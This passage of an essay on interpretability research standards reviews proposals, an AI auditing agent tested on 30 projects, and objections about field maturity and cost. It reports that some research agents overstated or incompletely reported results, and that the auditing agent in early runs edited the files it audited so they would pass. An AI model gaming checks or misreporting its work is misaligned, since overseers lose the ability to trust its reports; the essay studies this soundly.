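Lan and colleagues point to other fields that have benefited from shared standards. Biologists, for example, agreed on the minimum information a paper must give about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. But the platform needs active users, and they admit they haven't recruited them yet. They hope to attract people with public credit for reviews and replications, similar to the reputation programmers build on GitHub. It is unclear whether this credit would compete with the rewards for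 publishing new methods.

The calls for standards are also less independent than they look. Fazl Barez, who led the survey that proposed the five dimensions, co-wrote the papers by Lee and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues.

Bai and colleagues built an AI agent to audit interpretability research more directly. The agent reads a project's report, checks it against the code, runs the code, and tests whether the findings extend to new data or another model. They applied it to 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of these, ten by repeating established research and ten by investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories from papers by human researchers.

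More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether their claims, methods and evidence were consistent. The first figure doesn't mean that 90% of published interpretability papers can't be reproduced, because AI agents produced two thirds of the projects and a single failed check was enough to count. Bai and colleagues also ran the audit three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. Some checks concern untidy code, such as repeated blocks, which doesn't make a result false.

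Some individual failures were serious. One AI agent, repeating the work on the indirect-object task, concluded that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis, even though its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name on average. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so using the smaller sample made the result look slightly worse, but a reader of the report could not have known how the agent got its number.

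The human researchers' projects had problems too. One repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in its paper, on probing and on resistance to attacks, so that part of the paper can't be checked. Another contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket, which is trivial to fix.

Human experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. The auditing agent found 67 of them and another 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, or let it read only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. This is good evidence that running the code matters, at least for this agent.

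The evidence that the agent can replace human auditors is weaker. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each project was examined by only one of them. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was auditing so that they would pass, until the researchers restricted its access. The experts also noticed things the agent missed, such as a reported average that came from a single task.

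Rerunning code can't find every kind of mistake. The code for the deception direction could run and reproduce every number even if the direction responded to persuasion. The agent's tests on new models and data might catch this, but Bai and colleagues found that some of those tests were shallow. For example, the agent might check only whether early layers had a similar function in another model.

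### Is it too early for standards?

One objection to setting standards is that the field is too young. Researchers disagree about what a feature is and whether to study directions, neurons or pieces of parameters, so a standard written today could favour the wrong units. It could also reward methods for scoring well on a bad measure. A later audit of SAEBench found two of its measures so unreliable that it recommended dropping them.

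Lan and colleagues agree that the field benefited from starting without rules, but think it now has enough experience to begin writing some. They want the rules to be minimal and open to revision, and say nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested it. This is reasonable for standards that don't require researchers to agree about features, such as comparing a direction with a random one or testing it on new situations. A required minimum score, such as 0.7 for necessity, would still be premature, because the score depends on the behaviour, the ablation and the reference value.

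Cost is a more practical objection. Barez and colleagues accept that measuring all five dimensions could be too expensive for large studies, and that tests with human participants are slow. Lan and colleagues add that exhaustive testing is infeasible for the largest models. Training one dictionary for such a model is expensive, and training five to measure seed stability takes about five times as much compute.

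Many of the most useful checks need little computing, time or money, though. Testing a random direction or counting words takes very little computing compared with training an autoencoder. Bai and colleagues' experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the agent usually took less than half an hour on AI-generated projects and about an hour on the others. Joshi and colleagues estimate that having eight language models label their claims cost about $139 in total. A researcher who can't run even these checks can still make a narrower claim.

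A method's success on a useful task may not be enough evidence for an interpretability claim, though pragmatists might say it is. Joshi and colleagues argue that a proxy task may not rule out explanations that fail on the real goal. The deception direction, for example, would look excellent if the proxy were sales conversations. Lan and colleagues add that someone has to define "working well" before anyone can check it. Practical tests are still worthwhile, but for both reasons they should include situations that differ from the ones used to develop the method.

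The objection on behalf of exploratory work deserves the most sympathy. Many discoveries start when someone notices an odd neuron or a strange pattern in a few transcripts. If that person had to complete five kinds of evaluation before telling anyone, other researchers might never hear about the discovery.

Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage such work, and that a paper with a narrow claim and clear limits contributes more than one whose wording goes beyond its evidence. A post that reads "this entry was active in 30 of the 40 transcripts I read, and I haven't intervened on it" already meets that standard, and it could be published on Lan and colleagues' platform.

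Much depends on how reviewers use the standards. Lan and colleagues worry that passing a checklist could create a false sense of rigour, and a hurried reviewer could just as easily reject a promising observation because it doesn't meet every item. Researchers who follow the advice may also lose attention to those who don't, since "we found the deception direction" is a catchier title than an accurate description of results from some sales conversations. Reviewers could reduce that disadvantage by asking for the stronger evidence only when a paper makes the stronger claim.
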